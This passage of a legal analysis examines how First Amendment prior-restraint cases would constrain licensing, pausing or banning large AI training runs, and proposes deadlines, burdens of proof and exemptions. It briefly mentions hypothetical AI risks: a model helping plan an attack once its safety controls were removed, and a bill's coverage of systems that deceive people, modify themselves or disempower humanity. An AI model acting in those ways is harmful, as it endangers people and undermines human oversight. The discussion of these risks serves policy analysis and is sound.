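In *Freedman*, the U.S. Supreme Court required a decision within a "specified brief period" but declined to set rigid limits. It wanted courts to rule much faster than they had in Maryland, where the first ruling had taken four months and the final one six. As a model, it cited a New York law against obscene books that it had upheld in *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957). Under that law, an official who wanted to stop the sale of a book had to sue the seller. The seller could insist on a trial within one day after both sides had set out their positions, and the judge had to rule within two days after the trial ended.

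*Kingsley Books* did not test that timetable, because the sellers of the *Nights of Horror* booklets agreed to a temporary ban and, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, did not push for the quick trial. A judge can also read a booklet in an evening, but nobody could read everything a language model might write.

Chicago's film censorship shows how steps that each look reasonable can add up to a long delay. The police had three days to inspect a film and three more to decide. An exhibitor who lost had seven days to appeal to a board, which had 15 days to review the film, 15 more to hold a hearing and five to announce the result. If the board also refused, it had to sue within ten days of the hearing. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court counted 50 to 57 days before a judge was involved, and held that this was not a brief period.

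Chicago's scheme had a second fault. A local court rule required a hearing within five days after the exhibitor answered the lawsuit, but nothing guaranteed a prompt decision. The trial judge also said he would have the hearing rule changed, because people with broken heads and fractured legs mattered more to him than "bleeding hearts". A drafter therefore has to set deadlines for both the hearing and the ruling, and should put them in the statute.

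The most useful deadlines come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971). Customs agents had seized photographs from a traveler, Milton Luros, some of them meant for an edition of the *Kama Sutra*. The customs law sent such seizures to court but set no time limits. Six justices upheld the law by reading into it limits of 14 days for the government to sue and 60 more for the trial court to decide. They chose these limits because government lawyers and judges had often met them in earlier cases, although in others the government had taken as long as six months to sue. They did not consider 74 days excessive for importers, whose goods already take a long time to arrive. Delays that the importer caused did not count.

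The government sued Luros after 13 days. Justice Black complained in dissent that it had "conveniently stayed within these judicially manufactured limits by one day".

A drafter shouldn't rely on judges to add missing deadlines. The U.S. Supreme Court can add them to a federal law but not to a state law, because its interpretations of state law aren't binding. But in 1971 it refused to repair even a federal postal law, which never authorized the agency to seek a court ruling. The evaluation permit also lacks that authorization.

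The U.S. Supreme Court accepted waits in two other cases, one where the wait hardly silenced anyone and another where it had nothing to do with content. In *Heller v. New York* (1973), 48 days passed between a seizure and a ruling, but the authorities had taken one copy of a film, and nothing showed that the theater had to stop screening it. In the other case, Chicago's park officials had 14 days to decide on a permit and could take another 14 if they told the applicant in writing. A rejected applicant then had seven days to appeal to the superintendent, who had seven days to answer.

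A licensing law needs a written deadline even if officials have acted quickly in the past. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it had always licensed charity fundraisers quickly. But that record came from years when fundraisers could start work as soon as they applied, so delay didn't stop them from speaking. Once the state made them wait for approval, delay kept them silent, and the Court struck down the licensing requirement.

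| Scheme | Time involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York book law, 1957 | Trial within 1 day, ruling within 2 days after it | Upheld |
| Maryland films, 1965 | No limit; 4 months to a first ruling in one case | Struck down |
| Chicago films, 1968 | 50 to 57 days before the city sued; no limit for the ruling | Struck down |
| Customs seizures, 1971 | 14 days to sue, 60 more for the ruling | Upheld, with these limits read in |
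| New York film seizure, 1973 | Ruling within 48 days of taking one copy | Accepted |
| North Carolina fundraisers, 1988 | No limit | Struck down |
| Chicago parks, 2002 | 14 days, or 28 with notice | Upheld for a content-neutral permit |

For an agency that judges content, 14 days is the only figure in this list with direct support, and more than seven weeks is clearly too long. Nobody has tested the range in between. An agency that wanted 28 days could argue that a training plan is harder to assess than a film, and it might win, since the Court said in 1971 that the limits may vary with the context.

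### Whether a training run can wait

Delay harmed films less than it might have because distributors schedule them well in advance. The Court in *Freedman* suggested letting an exhibitor submit a film early enough for a court to finish its review before the opening, so that he could advertise as usual. Otherwise, he might win his case only after the best time to show the film had passed.

A developer also has to prepare for a large training run by securing chips and electricity, collecting text and testing its methods on smaller models. If it applied for a license while builders were still installing the chips, the whole procedure might not delay the run at all. Unlike a finished film submitted to censors, however, a training plan can change until the last day, and filing early would be pointless if every change required a new application. The statute could list the few changes that restart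 the review period, such as doubling the number of operations or moving to another data center, and require only a notice for the rest.

Early filing should also be optional. A law that required every developer to apply six months before training would impose a six-month wait on anyone who was ready sooner, and a court would probably count all six months as licensing delay.

How much a wait matters depends partly on how long the training itself takes. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would take

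1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10⁶ seconds,

which is about 35 days. With 25,000 of the same chips it would take 139 days, and with faster chips less. So the 74 days that were acceptable for imported photographs could be twice as long as the run. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, though a sensible developer would find other work for most of them.

Testing adds to the total. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. A two-month review would be a substantial delay by comparison, but not an absurd one. That example is old, however, and developers now release models much more often. Before setting deadlines, a legislature should get current figures from several companies, under oath if necessary, because every developer has an interest in describing its schedule as tight.

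### A calendar for the evaluation permit

The calendar below shows how a contested application could go from filing to a court judgment in 60 days. It assumes that the legislature has replaced "safe" with a definite standard and given the agency the power to sue.

| Day | Step | Days since last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files its training plan and test results | – |
| 2 | The agency lists any missing documents; it gets only one chance to do this | 2 |
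| 10 | The agency sends the developer its objections and the evidence for them | 8 |
| 14 | The agency issues the permit or sues to stop the run | 4 |
| 17 | A judge hears both sides and rules on an interim order | 3 |
| 24 | The developer answers the lawsuit | 7 |
| 38 | Both sides finish exchanging evidence and expert reports | 14 |
| 45 | The trial begins | 7 |
| 50 | The trial ends | 5 |
| 60 | The judge decides | 10 |

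The agency's part takes 14 days and the court's takes 46, so both fit within the 1971 limits, with two weeks to spare. Like those limits, the calendar ends with the trial court's decision. The statute should add that if the agency loses there, the developer may start training unless an appeals court orders otherwise.

Fourteen days is very little time to study a model, but the evaluation permit concerns earlier models, which exist long before the application arrives. If developers gave the agency access to each large model when they released it, officials could do most of the testing in advance and spend the two weeks on the new plan.

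The government has worked at this speed before. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin considered a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive* delivered the article to the Department of Energy on February 27 and asked it to check the technical details. The government sued on March 8 and got a temporary order the next day. On March 26, after both sides had asked for more time to gather expert statements, Judge Robert Warren issued a longer injunction, 27 days after the magazine had submitted the article. However, the Department of Energy was acting in an emergency, and the AI agency would need to work this fast on every application it opposed.

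An interim order could let the run begin and require a pause at 10²⁶ operations, instead of blocking it completely. *Freedman* allows interim orders only to preserve the status quo, and the model clause already lets anyone train a model with up to that many operations without a permit. On the 100,000-chip cluster, the run would reach that limit in about 29 days. If the judge gave this order on day 17, the developer would pause on day 46 and wait two weeks for the judgment. Engineers regularly save copies of the weights during training, so they could resume where they stopped. This solution is weaker if the developer has found a method that gets far more ability from the same compute, but a judge who saw evidence of that could set a lower limit.

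### Producing evidence, persuading the judge and starting the lawsuit

A drafter has to assign three duties that people often lump together as "the burden of proof": producing evidence, persuading the judge and starting the lawsuit. The side that has to persuade the judge loses if the judge remains unsure. *Freedman* required the censor to start the lawsuit and persuade the judge. It left the exhibitor with part of the duty to produce evidence, since Maryland could still require him to hand over the film.

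The reasons for placing the burden of proof on the government come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). California gave veterans a property-tax exemption but denied it to anyone who advocated overthrowing the government by force. Applicants had to sign an oath that they did not advocate this. Lawrence Speiser and another veteran refused and lost the exemption. Even if a veteran signed, a tax assessor could disbelieve the oath, and the veteran then had to prove to the assessor, and later to a court, that he had not engaged in criminal advocacy.

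The Court assumed that California could deny the exemption to people whose speech was criminal, and still ruled for the veterans. Every trial carries some risk that the judge will get the facts wrong. If the speaker has the burden of proof, he bears that risk, so he will avoid speech that might look unlawful, including much that is legal. The effect is worse when the standard is vague and the evidence is complicated, and it is also very hard to prove a negative.

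All of this applies even more to a developer that has to prove that a future model *won't* be dangerous, as many proposals for AI licensing require. Mark and Scher describe approval schemes in which a company must "demonstrate safety" with extensive testing and analysis before it may market its product. They think the procedures in such a scheme would give developers enough legal protection. That seems too optimistic if a court finds that *Freedman* applies, because those procedures would still leave the burden of proof on the developer instead of the government.

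Supporters of requiring developers to prove their models are safe have a serious argument. The developer creates the risk, understands its own model far better than any official, and can afford the research. Makers of drugs and aircraft have to prove safety for similar reasons. It also seems backwards to let training go ahead when nobody knows whether a model is safe, just because the government couldn't prove it unsafe.

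The developer's better knowledge is a good reason to make it produce evidence, but not to make it lose whenever the evidence is unclear. *Speiser* accepted that the law may sometimes shift the duty to produce evidence to the party better placed to know the facts, if this causes no hardship. The comparison with drugs is stronger, and it would settle the matter if models weren't used to produce speech. An agency could still argue that a training permit aims to prevent computer break-ins and affects speech only incidentally. The Court in *Speiser* excused some loyalty oaths for union officers and public employees on similar grounds, because their main purpose was to prevent strikes or protect sensitive jobs. That argument fits the checklist permit, where the developer only files the listed documents, but fits badly where officials judge a developer by the text its models wrote.

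A softer version of the safety-proof rule would presume that any run above a compute threshold is dangerous and let the developer rebut the presumption. North Carolina similarly presumed that a charity fundraiser's fee was unreasonable if it exceeded 35% of the money raised, and let the fundraiser show otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in *Riley* because the percentage was only loosely related to fraud, and because fundraisers would have to defend their fees case by case. The state argued that courts would define "reasonable" over the years, but the Court said speakers can't be made to wait years to learn what the law allows.

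Compute is probably a better sign of danger than a fundraiser's fee is of fraud, since larger runs tend to produce more capable models. But a capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and a developer just over the compute threshold would face the same uncertainty as a fundraiser who charged 36%. Chief Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, doubted that the fundraisers would be scared out of the state and suggested they might be "a far doughtier breed than the Court realizes". Large AI companies are even harder to scare off, which may make judges less sympathetic, but that doesn't help a university laboratory that needs the same permit.

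*Riley* also shows what an agency may ask for. The Court let North Carolina require fundraisers to file financial information and suggested that the state publish it. An AI agency could likewise demand test results and incident reports without making the developer prove anything. The duties might be divided like this:

> (1) The applicant must file its training plan, its security records and the results of the Schedule 3 test on its most recent model. (2) Within 14 days the Agency must issue the permit or ask the District Court to prohibit the run. (3) In court, the Agency must prove that the run would create a danger listed in Schedule 6. The Court must not presume danger from the size of the run. (4) If the Agency does not act within 14 days, the applicant may begin.

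The drafter should keep paragraph (1) separate from any duty to persuade. In *Speiser*, the Court held that the veterans did not have to take even the first step of signing the oath, because the whole procedure put the burden of proof on them. If a permit law required a developer to prove safety, the developer could make the same argument and refuse to file its test results. The agency would then lose both its best source of information and its power to deny a permit.

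### What the government would have to prove

Under *Freedman*, a film censor had to prove that a film was obscene or otherwise outside the First Amendment's protection. Judges found obscenity hard to define, but they had earlier cases to work from and could watch the film. No category of unprotected expression corresponds to a dangerous model, and before training there is no model to examine. Paragraph (3) therefore can't just copy *Freedman*, and its effect depends on what Schedule 6 lists.

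The least ambitious approach is to make the agency prove that the run would break some other valid law, such as a rule about who may enter the data center. A judge could decide that easily. But the agency could then stop only dangers that lawmakers had already written a rule against, and the evaluation permit would become a checklist permit that also involved a trial.

If the agency wants to stop a training run because of what the model might do, the closest precedents are cases in which the government tried to stop a publication. The U.S. Supreme Court set a very high bar in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Justice Stewart was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents, but he ruled against it because he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Justice Brennan wanted proof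 that publication would inevitably cause something like the loss of a troopship. Justices Black and Douglas would never have allowed a prior restraint on publication.

Suppose the agency convinced a judge that a planned AI training run had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Most people would want to stop the run, but the agency would lose under Stewart's test because the catastrophe would not "surely" happen. The agency would lose even under an ordinary civil standard, which asks whether the harm is more likely than not.

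Judge Warren avoided this problem in the hydrogen bomb case by comparing the two mistakes he could make. He admitted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but the error could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk" and ruled for the government.

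That is very nearly the argument for AI licensing, and it has an obvious appeal. It also has no natural stopping point. Let C be the cost of stopping a harmless run, L the loss from allowing a catastrophic one, and p the chance of catastrophe. Comparing the two mistakes favors stopping the run whenever

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (L + C).

If the loss is a million times the cost, a chance of slightly less than one in a million is enough. A government lawyer could make the loss larger still by describing it as human extinction, and would then win every case without showing anything about the particular training run. A court that used this reasoning would therefore also need to require a minimum probability.

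Warren relied on more than a large L. He could read the article, and he found that it contained key ideas that were not available to the public. The bomb it described already existed and was known to work. Congress had also defined and restricted this kind of information in the Atomic Energy Act. Warren considered this the most important difference from the Pentagon Papers case, although he added that he would have granted the injunction without the statute. His order covered only the technical passages. An agency opposing a training run would be relying on a prediction rather than an existing article, and experts dispute the danger. It would also be asking the court to block everything the model might ever write.

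The decision is also weak authority because the magazine's appeal never produced a ruling. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, an encyclopedia entry, recounts that the government gave up after other newspapers published the information and that the article appeared in November 1979. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in October 1979, about six months after the injunction. The Maryland film appeal in *Freedman* took about as long, and that delay troubled the Supreme Court. The case is a useful example of how a trial judge may react to the threat of mass death, but a government that relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

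The agency's best chance is to turn its prediction into something it can measure. Schedule 6 might define one danger like this:

> It is more likely than not that (a) the planned model would complete at least 60 of the 100 tasks in the Schedule 3 test, and (b) an intruder of the kind described in Schedule 5 could copy the model's weights from the applicant's data center.

The agency could support part (a) with the scores of the developer's earlier models at different sizes, and part (b) with a trial break-in. It would not have to prove under either part that a catastrophe was likely. The legislature would have made that judgment about risk when it chose the 60 tasks and described the intruder, and it would have to defend those choices as part of the law. A court might still say that a theft that may never happen is not "direct, immediate" harm. But the developer could end the dispute by improving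 its security, which makes this a far milder restraint than an order never to train the model.

Predicting a model's score from earlier models' scores is uncertain, especially if the developer has changed its methods. If the predictions are wrong half the time, the agency will often lose. A drafter who finds that unacceptable should rely less on blocking training runs before they start and more on tests during training, when there is a model to measure.

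### How closely a judge should check the agency

Under *Freedman*, only a court that has heard both sides may impose a lasting restraint. The agency can have its own appeals board, but the board can't make the final decision, and a court would add the board's time to the agency's, as happened with Chicago's film censors.

The statute should also say how much weight the judge gives the agency's opinion. Judges reviewing agency decisions often ask only whether the agency had a reasonable basis for its factual findings. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies about what unclear statutes mean, but it left deference to agencies' factual findings largely unchanged.

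Ordinary deference to the agency would undo paragraph (3). The agency would only have to persuade the judge that a reasonable official could think the run was dangerous, rather than that it was dangerous. The developer would then have to show that no reasonable official could think so. This resembles California's procedure in *Speiser*, where the assessor's decision stood unless the veteran proved it wrong. The clause should therefore require the court to decide the facts for itself, on all the evidence, including evidence the agency never considered.

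A judge who knows nothing about machine learning may defer in practice anyway. Warren faced a similar problem with bomb design, where numerous experts contradicted one another in written statements. He considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided it would only add more opinions. An AI case could be easier if the dispute is about a test score, because a neutral expert can rerun the test and report the score. A neutral expert would help much less with a general claim that a model seems deceptive, since each side could find a distinguished scientist who agrees with it.

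### Secret evidence

Both sides in such a case would have information to keep secret. The agency might know from intelligence sources that a foreign government planned to steal the model's weights. The developer would want to protect its training methods, and neither side should publish a test transcript that explains how to attack a power grid.

Closed hearings can solve part of this problem. In June 1979, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin heard arguments in private on whether to lift the injunction against *The Progressive*. But excluding the developer is a bigger problem than excluding the public, because *Freedman* requires an adversary proceeding and a developer can't answer evidence it has never seen. If testers write in a secret report that a model helped plan an attack, only the developer's engineers may be able to tell that the testers had removed its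 safety controls first.

A workable rule would let the agency file classified evidence if it gave the full file to the developer's lawyers and at least one technical expert, all with security clearances. The judge could not rely on anything that the lawyers and expert had not seen. Clearances often take months, so the developer would have to arrange them long before it applied for a license. The agency would have to process them and could not use that power to choose the developer's lawyers.

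This rule would sometimes force the agency to choose between revealing a source and losing a case. Prosecutors already face that choice. Mark and Scher note that officials often deal with leaks internally because a public trial could expose more classified material. An AI agency would be tempted to avoid the choice in a way prosecutors can't, by refusing the permit and saying nothing. The duty to sue is meant to prevent this.

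The court should publish as much of its decision as it safely can. If other developers don't know why a run was too dangerous, they will have to guess, and they will avoid runs that the law allows.

### What happens when a deadline passes

To satisfy *Freedman*, the law has to treat an application as granted if the agency misses its deadline, as paragraph (4) does. If silence counted as a refusal or left the application open, the agency could stop a training run without giving reasons or going to court.

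Anyone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously will dislike this rule, because a small agency could let a dangerous model through when a few employees were out sick. The legislature can reduce that danger by funding enough staff and giving the agency a fast emergency procedure. Courts can act quickly in urgent cases. In 1979 the government got its first order against *The Progressive* one day after it sued, and Judge Warren heard both sides before issuing it. In the Pentagon Papers case, the U.S. Supreme Court scheduled arguments for a Saturday morning, told the parties they didn't need to have their briefs printed, and ruled four days after the hearing.

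Permission by default should also allow the developer only to begin training. The developer would still have to follow security rules and report incidents, and the agency could ask a judge to stop the run later if it found new evidence. Interrupting a training run is easier than undoing a film's showing. The statute should require evidence that the agency could not have had by day 14, so that the agency can't use this power to bring a case it should have filed by then.

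Developers can abuse deadlines too. A company could file ten applications on the same afternoon, or leave out an important document and supply it on day 13. The 1971 customs decision fairly excludes any delay that the applicant causes. The statute should define such delay narrowly, because an agency that could stop the clock whenever it wanted "further information" would have no deadline at all. Under the calendar, the agency therefore gets one chance to list what is missing.

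Judges miss deadlines too, and an agency can't do much about a busy court. A legislature can't make a judge rule faster, but it can decide what happens to the interim order when a ruling is late. If the order expires on day 74 unless the developer caused the delay, a slow court can't make a temporary pause permanent. The expiry date also gives the agency good reason to ask for an early trial date and have its evidence ready.

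## Testing a standing ban with narrow exemptions

A legislature could avoid the timetable for permits by banning all training above the compute threshold. Officials would have no applications to delay or refuse, so a complete ban raises fewer of the problems that worried the justices in *Freedman* and *Lakewood* than a permit rule does, even though it sounds harsher. But most lawmakers want to exempt weather forecasting or cancer research, or to end the ban once an agency has written safety rules, and some ways of doing this would recreate a permit system.

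### Why the power to ban doesn't include the power to license

Justice White argued in his *Lakewood* dissent that a city could ban newsracks from its sidewalks altogether, so letting the mayor allow a few took away nothing that newspapers had a right to.

The U.S. Supreme Court called this "greater-includes-the-lesser" reasoning and rejected it, because bans and licenses pose different dangers. A ban closes a channel of communication to everyone, including speakers the government likes, and courts ask whether some interest unrelated to speech justifies it. Under a licensing system without binding standards, an official can choose who may use the channel based on what they say. The majority never decided whether a complete newsrack ban would be lawful, since the mayor's power was unlawful either way.

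Two cases about loudspeakers illustrate this most clearly. Samuel Saia, a Jehovah's Witness minister, preached through amplifiers in a park in Lockport, New York, where the law required the police chief's permission. The chief gave it once, then refused to renew it after people complained. In *Saia v. New York* (1948), the Court struck down the ordinance because it set no standards for the chief's decision. Justice Douglas wrote, "Annoyance at ideas can be cloaked in annoyance at sound." Seven months later, in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the Court upheld a ban on sound trucks in Trenton, New Jersey, against a man who had used one to comment on a labor dispute.

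The *Lakewood* majority described *Kovacs* as upholding an absolute ban. That overstates it a little, because the lead opinion read Trenton's ordinance as covering only trucks that made "loud and raucous" noise. This detail is useful to a drafter because the police and a judge in Trenton applied that imprecise standard after the truck had made its noise, while Lockport's police chief decided beforehand who could make any noise at all.

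White objected that four justices in *Kovacs* thought the decision had repudiated *Saia*. The majority replied that courts had cited *Saia* hundreds of times in 40 years without treating it as overruled. So the distinction is fairly secure, and it favors a training ban with no waiver clause. Such a ban would still have to survive intermediate scrutiny, or strict scrutiny if a court found it content-based.

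### Prison terms and prior restraint

Courts don't ordinarily treat a criminal law as a prior restraint, even though a 20-year sentence may frighten developers more than any permit rule. The Supreme Court explained the distinction in *Alexander v. United States* (1993). Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen adult bookstores and theaters in Minnesota. A jury convicted him of racketeering because he had sold four magazines and three videotapes that it found obscene. The trial judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to forfeit his whole business and almost $9 million, although the jury had never reviewed most of his stock.

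Alexander argued that taking a bookseller's entire stock restrains his future sales. The Court disagreed and reserved the term "prior restraint" for court and agency orders that forbid particular communications before they occur. Alexander could open another shop without anyone's approval, using money unconnected to his crimes. Justice Kennedy objected in dissent that the government could now destroy a bookseller's lawful books as punishment for a few unlawful ones.

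Under a criminal training ban, the government has to act first and prove its case to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. This is more than *Freedman* required of a film censor. *Alexander* shows that a ban enforced by prosecution is probably not a prior restraint. It doesn't show that the government may ban training, because it concerned sales of obscene material, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

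A vague ban can still work like a license. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court considered campaign-finance rules that ran to 568 pages. Speakers didn't have to ask the Federal Election Commission for advice first, but the commission had issued 1,771 advisory opinions since 1975. The Court thought that, in practice, a speaker who wanted to avoid prosecution had to ask for permission. A developer that can't tell whether a training ban covers its next model will also ask, and the agency will decide whether the training run goes ahead, with no deadline and no court involved.

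### Exemptions written into the statute

The model ban exempts a system that "only forecasts weather or only predicts the structure of molecules". The legislature decides once, for everyone, what is exempt. A developer who decides that its system qualifies can start training without asking anyone for permission, so the exemption doesn't trigger the speech-licensing rules.

The risk is that the exemption will depend on the subject of the speech. Chicago banned picketing near schools during school hours but exempted peaceful picketing over labor disputes. Earl Mosley, a postal worker, had spent months walking outside a high school with a sign accusing it of racial discrimination. He could have stayed if his sign had supported striking teachers. In *Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley* (1972), the Court struck down the ordinance because it treated labor picketing differently from other picketing.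 The ruling did not depend on whether the city could have banned all picketing there.

A training ban could easily repeat Chicago's mistake by exempting models according to topic. If an exemption for systems that only forecast weather covers a large language model that writes weather reports in English, the law permits that model but forbids an otherwise identical one that writes about elections. A safer exemption would describe the form of the output, such as a grid of temperatures and wind speeds or a list of atomic coordinates. A challenger could reply that those numbers are information too, but the legislature could then explain its choice by what the system can do, without mentioning any topic.

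Exemptions based on viewpoint are worse. Congress once let actors wear military uniforms only if the portrayal did not "tend to discredit" the armed forces. In 1970 the Court reversed the conviction of Daniel Schacht, who had worn a uniform in an antiwar skit, even though it assumed that Congress could have banned the costumes completely. An exemption for models that "promote public confidence in science" would have the same flaw.

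Even a neutral exemption can weaken the case for a ban. The city of Ladue, Missouri, banned most signs at people's homes, with ten exceptions, including one for "for sale" signs. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Court ruled for a woman who had put a small antiwar sign in her window, and noted that exemptions can make a government's stated reason for a ban less believable. If a legislature bans large training runs because thieves might steal the weights, and then exempts any company with a defense contract, a judge will wonder how serious the danger is. An exemption for weather models is easier to defend, because a thief would gain little by stealing one.

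A drafter should also specify what happens if a court finds an exemption unlawful. In Schacht's case, the Court deleted the unlawful condition, so more people could use the exemption. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), it deleted the entire exemption. Congress had banned automated calls to cell phones and later exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. Political consultants argued that this exemption made the whole ban invalid. The Court agreed that the exemption was unlawful but kept the ban, so the consultants still couldn't make their calls.

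### Classes exempted by published rule

Legislators can't foresee every harmless use, so they may let an agency add exemptions later. Copyright law has such an arrangement, which has survived a First Amendment challenge. Since 1998, a federal statute has banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress exempts classes of works if the ban would otherwise harm people who use them lawfully.

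Matthew Green, a computer security professor, wanted to publish a book on his research that included code for getting past such locks. Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device for editing encrypted video. They sued in 2016 and argued, among other things, that the Librarian was running a licensing system for speech without the *Freedman* safeguards. The exemptions sometimes looked like judgments about speech. For example, documentary makers who wanted film clips got an exemption before most makers of fiction did.

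The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Green and Huang twice in *Green v. Department of Justice*. In 2022, it refused to protect Huang's device from the statute while the lawsuit continued, reasoning that the statute was aimed at what code does to a lock, not at what it expresses. Green's claim failed at that stage because the government conceded that his book would be lawful. In 2024, the court rejected their challenge to the statute as written, including the claim that the exemption process was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

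The 2024 result fits the distinction in *Lakewood*. Under the copyright law, the Librarian issues a public rule for a whole class of works. Anyone who fits the class can use the exemption without applying. The Librarian doesn't decide whether a particular person may speak, so she has less room to punish a critic. The law survived even though she may consider "such other factors" as she thinks appropriate, which is close to the wording that led the Court to strike down Lakewood's ordinance.

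An AI agency shouldn't rely too heavily on *Green*. Breaking a digital lock is less closely connected to expression than training a language model is, and the decision binds only courts in the District of Columbia. Also, millions of people own DVDs, but only a few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations, so an exempt class could contain a single developer. If the agency exempts "biomedical language models trained by a nonprofit in a hospital-owned data center", and only one such developer exists, the exemption is in effect an individual waiver. The statute should forbid the agency to name a developer and require it to define each class by features that another developer could copy.

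### Waivers for one applicant at a time

The speech-licensing rules apply most clearly to a ban when an official can exempt individual applicants from it. The model ban's "public interest" waiver gives the Secretary the same kind of power that Lockport's police chief had. If training meets the nexus test, a developer can challenge that power without applying for a waiver, and the government can't defend it by proving that the ban would be lawful without the waiver.

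Replacing "public interest" with definite criteria would solve the worst problem. But if the Secretary must grant a waiver to everyone who meets written conditions, the waiver is a permit. It needs a deadline and prompt court review, and the full *Freedman* safeguards if she judges the content of models' output.

A developer who sues could win and still be unable to train, however, because a court could strike the waiver and leave the ban in place for everyone, as in the case about automated calls. The most likely challenger is therefore a company that has no hope of a waiver and has just seen a competitor get one. To discourage such suits, a legislature could state that the ban stays in force if a court strikes the waiver clause. It should think carefully before choosing the opposite rule, under which one badly drafted waiver would invalidate the whole ban.

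An attorney general can also grant a waiver informally by promising not to prosecute a favored company. Courts rarely review such decisions. A statute can at least require the government to publish any such promise and offer it to every developer in the same position.

### A pause that lasts until an agency writes its rules

As long as a pause applies to everyone, no official chooses between speakers, so it is closer to the Trenton ban than to the Lockport permit. But if the pause ends when an agency finishes its rules, the agency can extend it by working slowly.

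In 1988, Seattle stopped issuing licenses for new strip clubs for 180 days while it studied where to put them. It kept renewing the pause for 17 years, and in 2005 a federal judge ruled that the pause had become an unconstitutional prior restraint. An AI agency that missed its deadline by a few months would have a much stronger defense than Seattle had, but a court would have little reason to trust that a pause is temporary if the law has no end date.

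Congress could keep the decision for itself. Sanders proposed this in March 2026 in a different bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, jobs and energy, one of which would have to expressly end the moratorium. No agency could end or prolong the moratorium to reward friendly companies or punish hostile ones.

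But that moratorium would last only until Congress passed laws creating new permit systems. Those laws would require the federal government to approve AI products before release, to ensure that they did not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". A standard that broad would need a great deal of work to meet *Lakewood*'s requirements. The laws would also let affected communities approve or reject each data center, and a town council that could do so for any reason might reject one because it disliked the company's chatbot. A court would probably treat the local decision as an ordinary building permit, but the federal approval looks much more like a license to publish.

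The simplest solution is a statute that pauses training for a fixed period, such as 18 months, and lets it resume after that whether or not the agency has finished. People who consider the danger extreme will find this reckless, since training would restart without rules if the agency failed. They could instead have the statute replace the pause with a fallback when it ends, such as the checklist permit, which needs little preparation.

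### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined a permanent ban, a pause and a later licensing system in one bill. Sanders's office announced the planned bill on September 3, 2026, in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The sponsors introduced it on September 23, and it had no number yet when Roll Call published *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that afternoon. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

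The permanent ban would bar anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The definition seems to have changed between the announcement and the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

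The newer wording is better. Chatbots already match people on a broad range of written tasks, so the summary's version might have banned products that millions of people use. But "most domains or tasks" still requires someone to decide how to count domains and tasks. A model might beat people at 60 of 100 tasks on one list and 40 of 100 on another. A developer also can't run this test before training, when it needs to know whether the training would be a crime.

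The sponsors' summary also covered systems able to disempower humanity by "undermining the U.S. government". That phrase would cover a plan to disable the army's communications, but it would arguably also cover a very persuasive series of articles against the President. A drafter who means violence or computer attacks should name them.

Roll Call reported a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters for deception, because almost any language model can write something deceptive if asked. A ban on that ability would cover nearly the whole industry, and it would depend on the words models produce. If deception is only a reason for closer inspection, the First Amendment problem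 is much smaller.

The bill would immediately pause development of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hoped for medical breakthroughs. But the summary contains no exemption for medical models, so the pause would also cover those that reach the threshold.

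The threshold is a tenth of the one in the model clauses. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example could finish a run of that size in about three days, for about $14 million in rental costs. Many more organizations can afford that than a flagship model, which would help the government argue that its law is general.

Tying the end of the pause to full staffing is a weakness. Agencies are rarely fully staffed, and a President could prolong the pause by leaving a few senior jobs empty. He couldn't easily use that power against one developer, since the pause would apply to all of them, but companies that want to resume training would have good reason not to annoy him. A fixed date, or a rule that training may resume once the department publishes its regulations, would remove most of this pressure.

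After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The speech-licensing rules would apply again if this licensing system met the nexus test.

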